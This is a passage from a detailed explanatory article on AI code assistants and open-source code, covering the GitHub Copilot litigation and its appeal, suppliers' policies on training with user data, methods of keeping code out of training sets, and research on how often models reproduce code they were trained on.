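The programmers relied mainly on section 1202 and on breach of their licences as contracts, and added state-law claims such as unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Because they did not sue for copyright infringement, they avoided the registration requirement and kept fair use from becoming the main issue. As a result, the case would not answer the question most programmers cared about, whether the companies had needed permission to train on the code at all.

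*Computer Coders Appeal $9 Billion Copyright Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026) puts the possible statutory damages at more than $9 billion. The complaint assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one unlawful suggestion, and counted three violations per suggestion for omitting the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms. That makes 3.6 million violations, which come to $9 billion at the minimum of $2,500 each.

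Both assumptions can be challenged. If a court counted one violation per suggestion, the minimum would fall to $3 billion. If, in addition, only one user in a hundred had received such a suggestion, it would be $30 million. The programmers had no evidence of how many users had received their code, so the $9 billion figure shows how the penalty grows with the number of users but is weak evidence of the harm.

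### The dismissals

In his first ruling, in May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the state-law claims, some with permission to refile, but kept the claims for removal of notices and breach of the open-source licences. He also found that the programmers could seek only an injunction against future copying, not money, because none had shown that Copilot had ever reproduced their own code.

The programmers then tested Copilot with their own files. They typed in the first few lines of a function that one of them, Doe 2, had published under the GPL. According to their amended complaint, Copilot completed it with only "cosmetic" differences. They reported similar results for Doe 1's MIT-licensed code and for Doe 5's code. The companies objected that the programmers had manufactured their own injury and that no ordinary user would enter such prompts. Tigar rejected this objection in the Northern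 District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) and let those three seek damages. Does 3 and 4 had no such examples and could still ask only for an injunction.

In the same order, however, he dismissed the section 1202(b) claim. Following earlier rulings, he read the statute as applying only when the copy without the notice is identical to the original. The programmers had weakened this claim in their amended complaint by saying that Copilot's output was "often a verbatim copy" but "even more often" a modification, and by describing several of their examples as variations or functional equivalents. Tigar did not separately discuss the complaint's allegation that Copilot had completed a software test by Doe 5 with a verbatim copy.

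The programmers tried again, citing research that found larger models memorize more of their training data. Tigar was not persuaded, partly because the same research found that Copilot rarely repeats memorized code in ordinary use. In June 2024 he dismissed the section 1202(b) claim for good.

Tigar's identical-copy rule was easy to criticise because the words "identical copy" do not appear in section 1202(b), and because under the rule someone could copy Ruth's code, delete her notice, rename one variable and escape liability. Other judges had disagreed about whether the section required an identical copy. On 27 September 2024 Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal before the rest of the case was over. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this one of the first such appeals involving AI.

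### The arguments on appeal

The programmers told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, that the statute contains no identical-copy requirement. They also argued that, even if it did, the companies had used exact copies of their files for training and removed the notices from them, according to Mealey's *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (2025). This second argument became known as the "input" theory because it concerns the code that goes into the model, while the "output" theory concerns the suggestions that come out.

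The companies relied less on the word "identical" than Tigar had. They argued that section 1202(b) applies only when someone has removed information from an existing work, and that nothing has been removed from a new suggestion. They also said that the programmers lacked standing, the personal stake a federal court requires before it will hear a claim.

Outside groups filed briefs on both sides. The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and two other publishing groups supported the programmers because an identical-copy rule would also weaken protection for books and articles.

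Most of the outside briefs favoured the companies. Chamber of Progress and CCIA, two technology industry groups, argued in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that the statute forbids removing a notice but does not require anyone to add one to a new work that resembles an old one. They warned that, if it did, any resemblance could lead to a claim worth thousands of dollars, against ordinary users as well as AI companies. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025), two groups that campaign for internet users' rights, also denied that Congress had created a new right of attribution. Authors Alliance and a group of law professors backed the companies too, so authors' organisations were on opposite sides.

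The industry groups are right that Congress did not write a general attribution rule for software. But they had less reason to worry about users like Lena, because section 1202(b) requires knowledge and she does not know the notice existed. The risk of excessive liability was greater for the companies, which know that the files they train on contain notices.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The court ruled for the companies on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller's opinion contains three separate holdings, and newspaper headlines about a "win for AI training" describe none of them very well.

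**Standing.** The programmers had the right to bring the claim because they plausibly alleged a substantial risk that the tools would reproduce their code without attribution. Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear* reports that the judges asked at the February hearing how likely infringement was. The judges' decision on standing helps future plaintiffs, who may not have to wait for a stranger to receive their code, but it does not mean that the alleged copying was unlawful.

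The programmers lost because their own allegations described a tool that creates "new works that never contained that information". The opinion, as quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), requires plaintiffs to allege that someone removed or altered the information "from copies of existing protected works". Alleging that a similar work lacks the information is not enough.

If Piet downloads Ruth's file, deletes the header and publishes the rest, he has removed her notice from a copy. But when Lena types `def to_seconds(` and Orlo's model generates the next ten lines piece by piece, those lines never carried a notice for anyone to delete.

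This rule differs from Tigar's. CCIA, whose side won, acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, and that merely similar works are not automatically exempt. A copy with one renamed variable can therefore violate the statute if someone removed its notice. But a word-for-word suggestion might not violate it, since the complaint included "essentially verbatim" examples and still failed.

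The ruling follows the ordinary meaning of "remove", but it is weak in treating a near-verbatim suggestion as a "new work". For the purposes of infringement, the ten lines are a copy of Ruth's code whether Orlo's software retrieved them from a disk or computed them from parameters, and Lena does not get the notice either way. Under the ruling, Ruth can still sue for infringement over that copy, but she would face the registration and damages problems that section 1202 would have let her avoid.

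The reasoning may also fit newer tools less well, such as coding agents, which can search the web and edit files by themselves. An agent working for Lena might download Ruth's file and paste in the function without its header. That looks much more like what Piet did than like predicting code from a model's parameters. The Ninth Circuit case did not involve such a tool.

**Input.** The court refused to consider the input theory because the programmers had forfeited it by not raising it properly in time. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* says they had not given the court sufficient notice that they wished to pursue it. The judges therefore did not decide whether a company breaks section 1202(b) by stripping headers from files before training.

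On its face, that theory fits the statute better than the output theory does. A training set contains exact copies of real files, and deleting the header from one is plainly removal. Linking that removal to infringement is harder. In June 2025 Judge Chhabria rejected such a claim in *Kadrey v. Meta* because he had already found the training to be fair use, which left no infringement for the removal to assist or conceal. A plaintiff may also struggle to establish standing if nobody outside the company saw the altered copy. Two federal judges in New York disagreed about this in late 2024, when one dismissed a claim by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI and the other allowed part of a similar claim by The Intercept.

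Later cases will have to settle the matter. In August 2026 a California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed copyright information from art used in training, but let the artist amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. Anthropic submitted the *GitHub* opinion in the music publishers' case one day after it appeared. The publishers allege, among other things, that Anthropic chose software that left out copyright notices when collecting web text. This claim concerns training input, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling on output should not decide it.

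Writing for EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling as a win for internet users and programmers. The ruling helps programmers who use Copilot at the expense of those who wanted it to credit them. The court did not decide whether training on their code was fair use, because nobody had asked it to.

There is no public report that the programmers asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Unless they did, they have until mid-December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

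### The two contract claims that remain

The appeal covered only section 1202(b), so two contract claims are still before Tigar. One is that the companies broke the programmers' open-source licences. The other, against GitHub alone, is that it sold licensed material when its terms forbade this. The companies did not challenge either claim in the motions that led to the January 2024 order. When they challenged the licence claim again later that year, Tigar declined "to reanalyze this issue", according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. No court has yet decided whether GitHub or OpenAI broke a contract.

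To win, the programmers must prove that a contract existed, that they kept their side of it, that the companies broke it and that this caused them harm. Whether a contract existed is open to dispute. Under the GPL, nobody has to accept the licence merely to receive or run a copy, but changing or distributing the program counts as acceptance because "nothing other than this License" permits those acts. A company with a fair use defence can reply that fair use permitted them, so it never accepted the licence.

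Proving a loss is also hard. In 2024 Judge Tigar refused to let the programmers claim punitive damages or the companies' gains from the code, which leaves them to claim for losses such as missed work or harm to their reputation. An order to include the missing notices with Copilot's suggestions might help them more, but it would be hard to carry out because the model has no record of where each suggestion came from.

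Contract claims arise under state law, and the US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that concern copyrightable works and assert rights equivalent to those of copyright. Lawyers call this pre-emption. A claim survives if it contains an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In the Northern District of California order, Tigar found no such element in the claims for unjust enrichment, negligence and interference with business relations, which he saw as claims of unauthorised copying under other names. According to Barry Sookman (2025), Judge Stein in New York reached the same result on unjust enrichment in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI.

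A contract claim has a better chance because, unlike a copyright claim, it rests on a promise. It is stronger still if that promise imposes duties beyond those in copyright law. In 2009, after *Jacobsen* returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed the contract claim because it sought to enforce the same rights as the copyright claim. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a judge in the same court let a contract claim under the GPL proceed, partly because the GPL's duty to publish source code goes beyond anything copyright law requires. By that reasoning, Ruth's contract claim would be stronger if she based it on the duty to share source code or to name her, rather than on the copying itself.

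### When a host sues: *Reddit v. Anthropic*

A host's terms can also bind an AI company that copies material from the host's site. In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic had breached Reddit's user agreement by collecting users' posts for training. Reddit could hardly have sued for infringement, because it does not own the copyright in most of those posts. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copyright, but the federal court sent it back to state court in March 2026.

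The decision helps website owners, but less than a ruling on the merits would, because it settles only which court hears the dispute. Anthropic can still argue in the state court that copyright law overrides the contract. Judge Alsup, another federal judge in California, accepted a version of that argument in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* in 2024. He held that the social network X could not use state law to control the copying of public posts that belonged to its users, because X would in effect have created its own private copyright system.

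Ruth gains little from either case while her code is on GitHub. Reddit is enforcing its own agreement, and an outside author usually has no right to enforce a contract between a host and its visitors. Orlo also wouldn't break GitHub's terms merely by copying her public library. A host that forbade collection for training could sue over a breach, but the host would decide whether to sue and would keep any money it recovered.

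## Keeping your own code out of training

Ruth has more control over her code before a company trains on it than she has afterwards in court. She has the most control over private code, because outsiders can normally get it only if somebody sends it to them. People often send it without thinking when they use a coding tool, so the tool's settings matter more than anything else she can change.

### GitHub's change of April 2026

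Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's policy has been to train on Copilot users' interaction data unless they opt out. The policy first applied to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, and in November Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* also listed the newer Max plan. GitHub exempts the Business and Enterprise plans, as well as students and teachers, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*.

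The data includes prompts, code, how users move around a repository, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The New Stack's *GitHub will train AI models on your Copilot data* (2026) reports that GitHub may keep prompts, suggestions and code snippets for up to five years, though often for less.

GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning in storage, but that promise covers less code as Copilot reads more of it. GitHub's terms define input as anything provided to an AI feature, including "code in your workspace". A tool that completes lines may need only the text around the cursor, but an agent asked to find a bug may open twenty files, all of which could become interaction data.

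Users can opt out by disabling "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training" under "Privacy" on the Copilot settings page. Opting out doesn't change Copilot's features. If a user had already refused to share data for product improvement, GitHub kept that choice. In Europe, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a ground in privacy law that lets a company use personal data without asking first but gives people a right to object.

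GitHub's main reason for the change is that a model can learn things from real use that aren't in published code, such as how programmers work and which suggestions they reject. After its trial with Microsoft's staff, it wanted data from a wider range of users. It left companies out because its contracts with them prohibit such training.

Most public responses to the policy were negative. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* counted 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on GitHub's discussion page. The respondents were self-selected and very few compared with the 26 million Copilot users GitHub reports, so their reactions are weak evidence of what other users think.

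The blog post *opt out is not consent* (2026) argues that Microsoft "knows what real consent looks like" because the company offers it to enterprise customers. The post also complains that GitHub's email did not link directly to the setting, and claims that most people would have refused if GitHub had asked them first. Nobody has published figures on how many would have refused, but the default matters only if many people never change it, and GitHub presumably expected that.

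Other users were less critical. One credited GitHub with announcing the change in a banner, and another pointed out that Slack, Notion and Figma also treat businesses better than individuals. The second user added that code is more sensitive, because someone with a personal account may be working on code their employer owns. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, for example, forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

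### What other suppliers do with prompts

GitHub is right that its policy is common in the industry. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) gives opt-out instructions for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI. The table below draws on that guide, the suppliers' terms, and two of their policy pages, Anthropic's *Data usage* and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

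| Supplier | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (Copilot) | Trains unless the user opts out | Does not train |
| Anthropic (Claude, Claude Code) | Trains if the user's setting is on, and then keeps data for five years; otherwise keeps it for 30 days | Does not train unless the customer opts in or sends feedback; normally keeps data for 30 days |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | Trains unless the user opts out | Does not train unless the customer opts in |
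| Google (Gemini) | Trains unless the user opts out | Does not train without the customer's permission |
| Cursor (now Grok Build) | May train when "Privacy Mode" is off | Does not train when "Privacy Mode" is on; an administrator can enforce it for a team |

One exception applies when someone rates an answer from Claude. Anthropic then stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. According to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, this applies to business customers too, so an employee can expose a company's code by clicking a thumbs-down button. The company can disable the button.

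The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* includes another exception. Anthropic may use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, whatever training setting the user chose.

Anthropic describes its training setting as a choice, which new users make at sign-up and existing users had to make by 8 October 2025. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, since users had to answer a pop-up window but the switch was already on. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, the setting covers "new or resumed" sessions, so it can apply to an old coding session if the user reopens it. Anthropic doesn't use a deleted conversation in future training.

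Cursor's promises are harder to judge because the company has a new owner. SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. According to Cursor (2026), the deal grew out of an April partnership meant to speed up the training of Cursor's models. Cursor's terms, as captured by ConductAtlas on 9 September, still promised that, with Privacy Mode on, customer data "will not be used for training by Cursor". That sentence doesn't mention SpaceX. Cursor separately promised that outside model providers won't train on the data. This may cover SpaceX's AI unit, which makes the Grok models, but the wording predates the purchase.

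The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* shows that employees took the risk seriously, although an investigation doesn't prove that any data reached SpaceX. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, so its users would be wise to check the terms again.

A company can also stop a tool from reading certain files. According to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026), administrators on the Business and Enterprise plans can list files that Copilot won't use as context. This is safer than an opt-out because the supplier never receives the code, so it can't keep or leak it.

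An individual can get the same protection by running a model on her own computer. Brethof AI's reviewers used Copilot's chat and agents in the editor VS Code through Ollama, a program for running models locally, without signing in to GitHub. But Ollama can also pass requests to models on remote servers, as it did in their test, so Ruth would have to make sure the model she uses runs on her computer.

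### One private repository, three plans

Ruth keeps a payroll program in a private repository under her personal GitHub account. She uses Copilot Free, Piet pays for Copilot Pro, and Lena has Copilot Business through her employer. None of them has changed any settings.

Lena writes a function that calculates overtime, and GitHub doesn't train on anything her Copilot sends. The next day Piet opens the same file and asks Copilot to add a rule for public holidays. Copilot sends Lena's function along with his request, and GitHub may train on both. The same would have happened if Ruth had asked, as Piet's subscription gives him no more protection than she gets on her free plan. Piet and Ruth each have to opt out, and Ruth can't do it for Piet even though she owns the repository.

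Ruth could instead move the program to a paid organisation, which is a shared workspace on GitHub. In its FAQ on the new policy, GitHub says it doesn't train on the contents of a paid organisation's repositories, whichever Copilot plan a person uses. It also says it doesn't train on any interaction data from accounts that are members or outside collaborators of a paid organisation. Lena's account probably meets both conditions.

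However, GitHub's terms contain no equally broad promise, and they describe themselves and the privacy statement as the "complete and exclusive statement of the agreement". Ruth and Piet would be safer opting out as well.

If Piet opts out on 1 June, it is unclear whether GitHub can still train on what he sent in May. GitHub's terms say that it will not "collect or use" his data for training from that date, which could cover data it already holds. Its announcement says only that it will stop collecting data. On either reading, opting out does not change a model that has already trained on Lena's function. Piet can ask GitHub to delete his personal data, but an overtime formula may not count as personal data.

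His opt-out also covers only GitHub. If he later pastes the function into Claude, what happens to it depends on Anthropic's setting. If the repository was ever public, somebody may already have copied it.

### Hosting code elsewhere

Opting out of Copilot training does not stop GitHub from training on a public repository, which the upload terms allow. Ruth can avoid those terms by publishing new code on another site. Codeberg's members voted for a promise not to train generative AI on users' code. SourceHut, a smaller host, goes further by banning outsiders from automatically collecting data for "training machine learning models" without its staff's permission. DeVault (2025) explains that SourceHut blocks the network addresses of those who ignore its rules.

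Not every alternative code host is an improvement. In August 2026 Cursor launched a code host, Origin, and switched it on by default for paying customers. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor had published no data terms for the service.

Moving also can't stop other people from reposting the code. The MIT licence and the GPL both let Piet put a copy of Ruth's library on GitHub, where an AI company can collect it as easily as if she had never left. Moving a popular library is therefore mostly a protest, though a small project that nobody copies might stay out of some datasets.

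### Blocking crawlers

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* calls this "a handshake agreement at best". Only the host can edit the file, so Ruth could edit it on her own server but not on GitHub.

A team at Duke University found in 2025 that bots obeyed robots.txt less often as its rules became stricter, and that some AI search crawlers rarely read it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires their crawlers to follow robots.txt. The file may therefore keep out reputable companies' crawlers but not those of less scrupulous companies.

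Some hosts use technical barriers instead. Codeberg installed Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small calculation before loading a page. A person browsing the site hardly notices the delay, but a crawler that requests millions of pages has to do a lot of computing. In August 2025 Codeberg reported that some AI crawlers had begun solving the calculations.

Barriers like this can keep a small server running, but they do much less to keep code out of training, because programmers normally download a repository with a single "clone" command, without visiting its web pages. A company that wanted the code could clone the repository "and nobody would notice anything unusual", as a contributor wrote in the forum thread *How to make sure that no AI model is training*. Ruth could stop that by requiring a login, but then the code would no longer be public in the usual sense.

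### Reservations and dataset opt-outs

A reservation of rights under EU law works better if software can find and read it. On her own site, Ruth could put one in robots.txt or in the information the server sends with each page, but on GitHub she controls neither. She could write it at the top of each source file so that every copy includes it, but there is no widely used standard for crawlers to check there. There is also no good evidence yet of how often AI companies act on reservations in individual repositories.

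Dataset opt-outs have a better record, though a limited one. In 2022 BigCode, a research project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, published The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code for training models. Programmers could search it for their GitHub username and ask BigCode to leave their repositories out of the next version. Before training its StarCoder2 models on the second version, BigCode removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, out of the more than 100 million repositories it had started with.

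BigCode evidently honoured the opt-out requests, but hardly anyone made one. Most programmers may not have minded, or may never have heard of The Stack, and the number of requests doesn't show which. An opt-out also misses copies of the code in other people's repositories and doesn't change models trained on an earlier version of the dataset. BigCode requires people who download The Stack to switch to newer versions as they appear, but it can't easily check that they do.

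Ruth could find her code because BigCode published a searchable list of the repositories in its training data. She can't use this method against most commercial models, because their makers don't publish such a list.

### Licences that forbid training

Ruth could add a clause to her licence that says "you may not use this code to train AI models", but her project would then no longer be open source by the usual standard. The Open Source Definition, a list of criteria kept by the Open Source Initiative, forbids licences from restricting the use of a program "in a specific field of endeavor". This rule was written to stop authors from excluding fields such as business or genetic research, and AI training looks like another.

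Open-source licences let people study and copy the text of code for any purpose, as well as use the program, so a supporter of the clause couldn't justify it by arguing that training only analyses code as text.

Changing the licence also has practical drawbacks. Many companies and Linux distributions accept only recognised open-source licences, so Ruth might lose users who have nothing to do with AI. She would need every copyright holder's agreement, and people could keep using old versions under the old licence.

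If Ruth added the clause to the GPL, recipients might delete it, because version 3 lets them remove any "further restriction" added to it. In *Neo4j v. PureThink*, a dispute over the AGPL, however, a federal trial judge in California held that a recipient could not remove a restriction the copyright owner had added. Ruth therefore couldn't be sure whether recipients could remove her clause.

All this would gain her little in the United States if training is fair use, because a company would not need her licence. The clause would matter more in the EU. Without the clause, a company that could no longer rely on the mining exception would use the permission in her GPL instead.

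### Making copyleft cover the model

Some developers would rather allow training on certain conditions. The programmer Hong, in *Histomat of F/OSS*, proposes a "Training GPL" that would let anyone train a model on the code if they released the model's parameters under a compatible copyleft licence and documented its training data. The same duties would apply to anyone who trained the model further, and to a company that only sold access to it over the internet, a case the ordinary GPL does not cover.

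Because this licence permits training, it avoids the most obvious conflict with the Open Source Definition. Hong presents it as the next step in copyleft. In Hong's account, the second version of the GPL dealt with companies that distributed programs without their source code, the third with devices that blocked modified software, and the AGPL with companies that ran programs on servers without distributing them. Hong sees training as the latest loophole and thinks programmers should close it in the same way.

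The history is slightly wrong, since the GPL's first version, from 1989, already required distributors to provide source code. More importantly, the earlier licences could impose new conditions because companies needed the copyright owner's permission to distribute or modify the programs. If a court decides that training needs no permission, a company can ignore the Training GPL just as it can ignore the MIT licence.

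A critic of the essay made this objection, and added that nobody can rebuild a model from its parameters without the training data. Hong accepted the point about rebuilding models, but answered the objection by saying that the new licence would at least turn an ambiguous case into an explicit violation and give programmers something to organise around. That may add to public pressure, but a court would still have to find that the company needed a licence.

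The proposal is most likely to work in the EU. If Ruth reserved her rights and offered her code under a Training GPL, a company that wanted to train on it there could not rely on an exception and would have to accept her terms. She would still have to prove that the company had used her code, which is much harder than recognising a copied program. Hong suggests that documentation and statistical tests could help.

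### Withdrawing code or reclaiming the models

Hong's essay is a reply to *On FLOSS and training LLMs*, a blog post that urges free-software developers to block crawlers, leave GitHub and shun people who use AI coding tools. Hong is also angry at AI companies but wants developers to demand that models trained on free software be made free too. "I want my code to be used for LLM training," Hong writes, as long as the result doesn't become a company's private property.

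Hong argues mainly that withdrawing code comes too late to hurt the largest companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic "have already scraped what they need". Withdrawal would mainly deprive people who build open models. Hong also expects that shunning would divide the community over questions nobody can settle, such as whether a contributor may use ChatGPT to find a bug.

The critic, who runs several small websites, replied that Anthropic's crawler was making more than 3 million requests a day to those sites and OpenAI's about 1 million, which suggests that the companies didn't already have everything they needed. Hong conceded the point and made a narrower claim instead, that individual withdrawals won't noticeably weaken the big companies' models.

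That narrower claim is probably right. One developer's library is a tiny part of the training data, and the companies that withdrawal is aimed at are also the best able to get around a block. But BigCode removed code when its owners asked, so refusals do the most harm to the projects that cooperate most. Hong's categories of big companies and open projects overlap, though. Meta's Llama, one of the essay's examples of an open model, comes from one of the largest technology companies in the world.

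No longer publishing code makes more sense as a personal decision than as a way to weaken AI companies. One programmer who had published under the GPL came to feel that this unpaid work mainly benefited companies scraping the web, and could no longer find a reason to publish. Keeping new code private keeps it away from crawlers, which neither robots.txt nor a new licence can guarantee, but it also keeps it from everyone the programmer wanted to help.

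## Checking whether generated code copies someone else's

Opting out and changing hosts don't affect code that models have already trained on, so people who ship generated code have to consider whether some of it is someone else's. Lena can search for code that matches her `to_seconds` suggestion, but if she finds a match, she has to decide whether it is a coincidence.

### Why models repeat some code

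A coding model generates text one token, or short piece, at a time. The chance of producing a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens. If the model gives each of the next 50 tokens in Ruth's file a probability of 99%, it will produce all 50 in about 60% of attempts. At 90% each, that falls to about 0.5%. A long exact copy is therefore likely only when the model gives every token a probability close to 100%.

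The best-documented reason models copy code is repetition in the training data. GitHub (2021) studied an early version of Copilot and found 41 suggestions that meaningfully quoted training data. Every quoted passage appeared in at least ten files, and 35 of the 41 appeared in more than a hundred. One was the text of the GPL, which appeared more than 700,000 times. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, found that models memorize simple passages more readily than complex ones, and that larger models memorize more.

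The prompt also affects whether a model copies code. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) says that a model may reproduce training data when the prompt closely matches the text that originally surrounded it. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT reproduced more copyleft code when it had more context. GitHub, however, found that Copilot mostly quoted near the start of a file, where it had little context. These findings can both be true because the effect depends on what the context contains. A long prompt that begins with the header and imports of Ruth's file makes her next line more probable, while several hundred lines of Lena's own program make it less probable.

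Copying also depends on how randomly the software picks tokens, which a setting called temperature controls. With greedy decoding, the least random option, the software always picks the most probable token. If each token in a 50-token passage had a 90% probability, greedy decoding would reproduce the passage every time, while ordinary sampling would do so about once in 200 attempts. In the ChatGPT experiment, a higher temperature reduced copying. Many researchers use greedy decoding, so their figures may not match what users of a coding tool see.

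### When a match shows memorization

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for memorization, in which researchers give a model 50 tokens from its training data and check whether it continues with the next 50. A match doesn't prove memorization, because some text is easy to predict.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked the open model OLMo 2 to complete passages from Wikipedia and checked the next ten tokens. The model got them right about 24% as often for passages it hadn't trained on as for passages it had, so roughly a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions were false positives. Cooper and colleagues propose also running every test on comparable text the model hasn't seen, and counting a match as memorization only if the passage's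 probability is higher than that baseline can explain.

A model can produce a near copy of a function without having trained on that particular copy. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a model from before and after it trained on certain functions. In one collection of Python functions, the later version of the open model OLMo-3-32B produced near copies of 1.6% of the functions, compared with 1.2% for the earlier version. Some of that code was probably routine, and the earlier version may have trained on similar copies from elsewhere.

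If Lena fails to get Ruth's function out of a model, that doesn't prove much either. The model may still have memorized the function, and a different prompt might produce it.

### How often models copy

GitHub's study is still unusual because the company could compare suggestions with the training data. Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work, and GitHub examined 453,780 of its Python suggestions. Software found 473 overlaps of at least 60 "words", counting every bracket and punctuation mark as a word. The researcher then removed repeats, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, and code that almost everyone writes the same way. That left the 41 quotations, or about one in 11,000 suggestions. A programmer who used Copilot for Python would have seen one roughly every ten weeks.

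Ruth's function has about 70 words when counted this way, so the software would have caught an exact copy. But if the model had renamed just the variable `number`, the longest run of matching words would have been no more than 29, and a filter that requires 60 in a row would have missed it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tested how often models copy when the prompt gives them every opportunity. They began by looking for a standard of similarity strict enough to rule out coincidence. A model called WizardCoder completed 10,000 functions from its training data and 10,000 that it had not trained on. The researchers settled on four conditions:

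- the original function's body has more than ten lines;
- its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the possible paths through the code, is above 3;
- the two texts score above 0.6 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1;
- they share at least one identical comment.

Only 24 completions met this standard, all of them for functions in the training data. A second round with two models produced 33, again all for functions in the training data. Five programmers and three lawyers then compared these 33 pairs without knowing where they came from. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

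The researchers then gave 14 models the openings of 4,187 widely reused functions. Of the three models that were best at coding at the time, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 produced strikingly similar code for 0.88% of the functions, GPT-4o for 1.12% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 2.01%. When asked for the licence, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was never right. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right licence for any copyleft code, in two cases out of five.

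These rates are about 100 to 200 times GitHub's, and the design of the test probably explains much of the gap. Half of the functions came from files that appeared in at least 54 projects, and each prompt included the original file's header, imports and description of the function. The standard also misses a lot of copying. Even an exact copy of Ruth's function wouldn't count, because the function has nine lines in its body, a complexity of 3 and no comments.

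Neither study shows how often current commercial models copy code. Newer models may memorize more because they are larger, or less because their makers remove more duplicates from the training data. Outsiders mostly can't repeat GitHub's study because they don't have the training data. The most recent figures come from open models. Meeus and colleagues found that 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions they tested were near copies that only the later version of the model produced.

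### The same behaviour in different words

Meeus and colleagues mainly looked for functional memorization, in which a model reproduces what a function does but writes it differently. They gave each model the start of a function from its training data, then had a coding agent run the original and the generated version on about ten sets of inputs. They counted the two as equivalent if the results agreed at least 80% of the time. To exclude functions that any capable model could have written, they also required the earlier version of the model to fail the same test.

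The tests covered four models and five programming languages, using only functions with logic that an author might want to protect, such as hard-coded business rules. The models reproduced between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions with the same behaviour but different wording. In the tests of OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioural test caught. About two-thirds of the functions that looked like copies did not behave like the originals.

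Suppose a model that had trained on Ruth's function gave Lena this one:

```python
import re

def to_seconds(text):
    sizes = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    pairs = re.findall(r"(\d+)([hms])", text)
    return sum(int(n) * sizes[u] for n, u in pairs)
```

It also turns "1h30m" into 5,400, but a text comparison probably wouldn't connect it to Ruth. Usually that isn't a copyright problem, because only the behaviour is the same. It is more serious when the behaviour is secret, such as a pricing formula that reached the supplier through a coding tool.

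The comparison between model versions is imperfect because the later version had also trained on other data, so in some cases it may simply have become better at programming.

### Training models to memorize less

Removing near-identical text from the training data may not be enough to stop a model from reproducing code. Among the Python functions that Meeus and colleagues tested, those that OLMo-3-32B reproduced almost word for word had 4.8 near-identical copies in the training data on average, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions that it reproduced only in behaviour had few near-identical copies, but the data contained 83 others with a similar meaning, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce.

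Catal and colleagues tested differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can change a model's parameters and adds random noise to each change. They applied it when fine-tuning six models, which means training finished models further on a smaller collection of data. The data came from 25 GitHub repositories newer than the models. They then prompted each model with the first half of each of 3,000 passages and checked whether it produced the second half.

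Even the mildest setting cut memorization of licence texts by about 70% and almost eliminated memorization of import statements. The models' scores on a standard coding test did not fall significantly. However, memorization of loops and branches, which are closer to what an author like Ruth would sue over, fell by only about 20%. The experiment also doesn't show that the method would work as well or as cheaply when a company trains a large model from scratch.

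A supplier can instead leave copyleft code out of the training data. The makers of StarCoder2 checked licences file by file, and none of that model's 13 strikingly similar completions in LiCoEval came from copyleft code. Thirteen completions are too few to prove much, and a model trained this way can still reproduce permissive code without the notice its licence requires.

### How a court decides that code was copied

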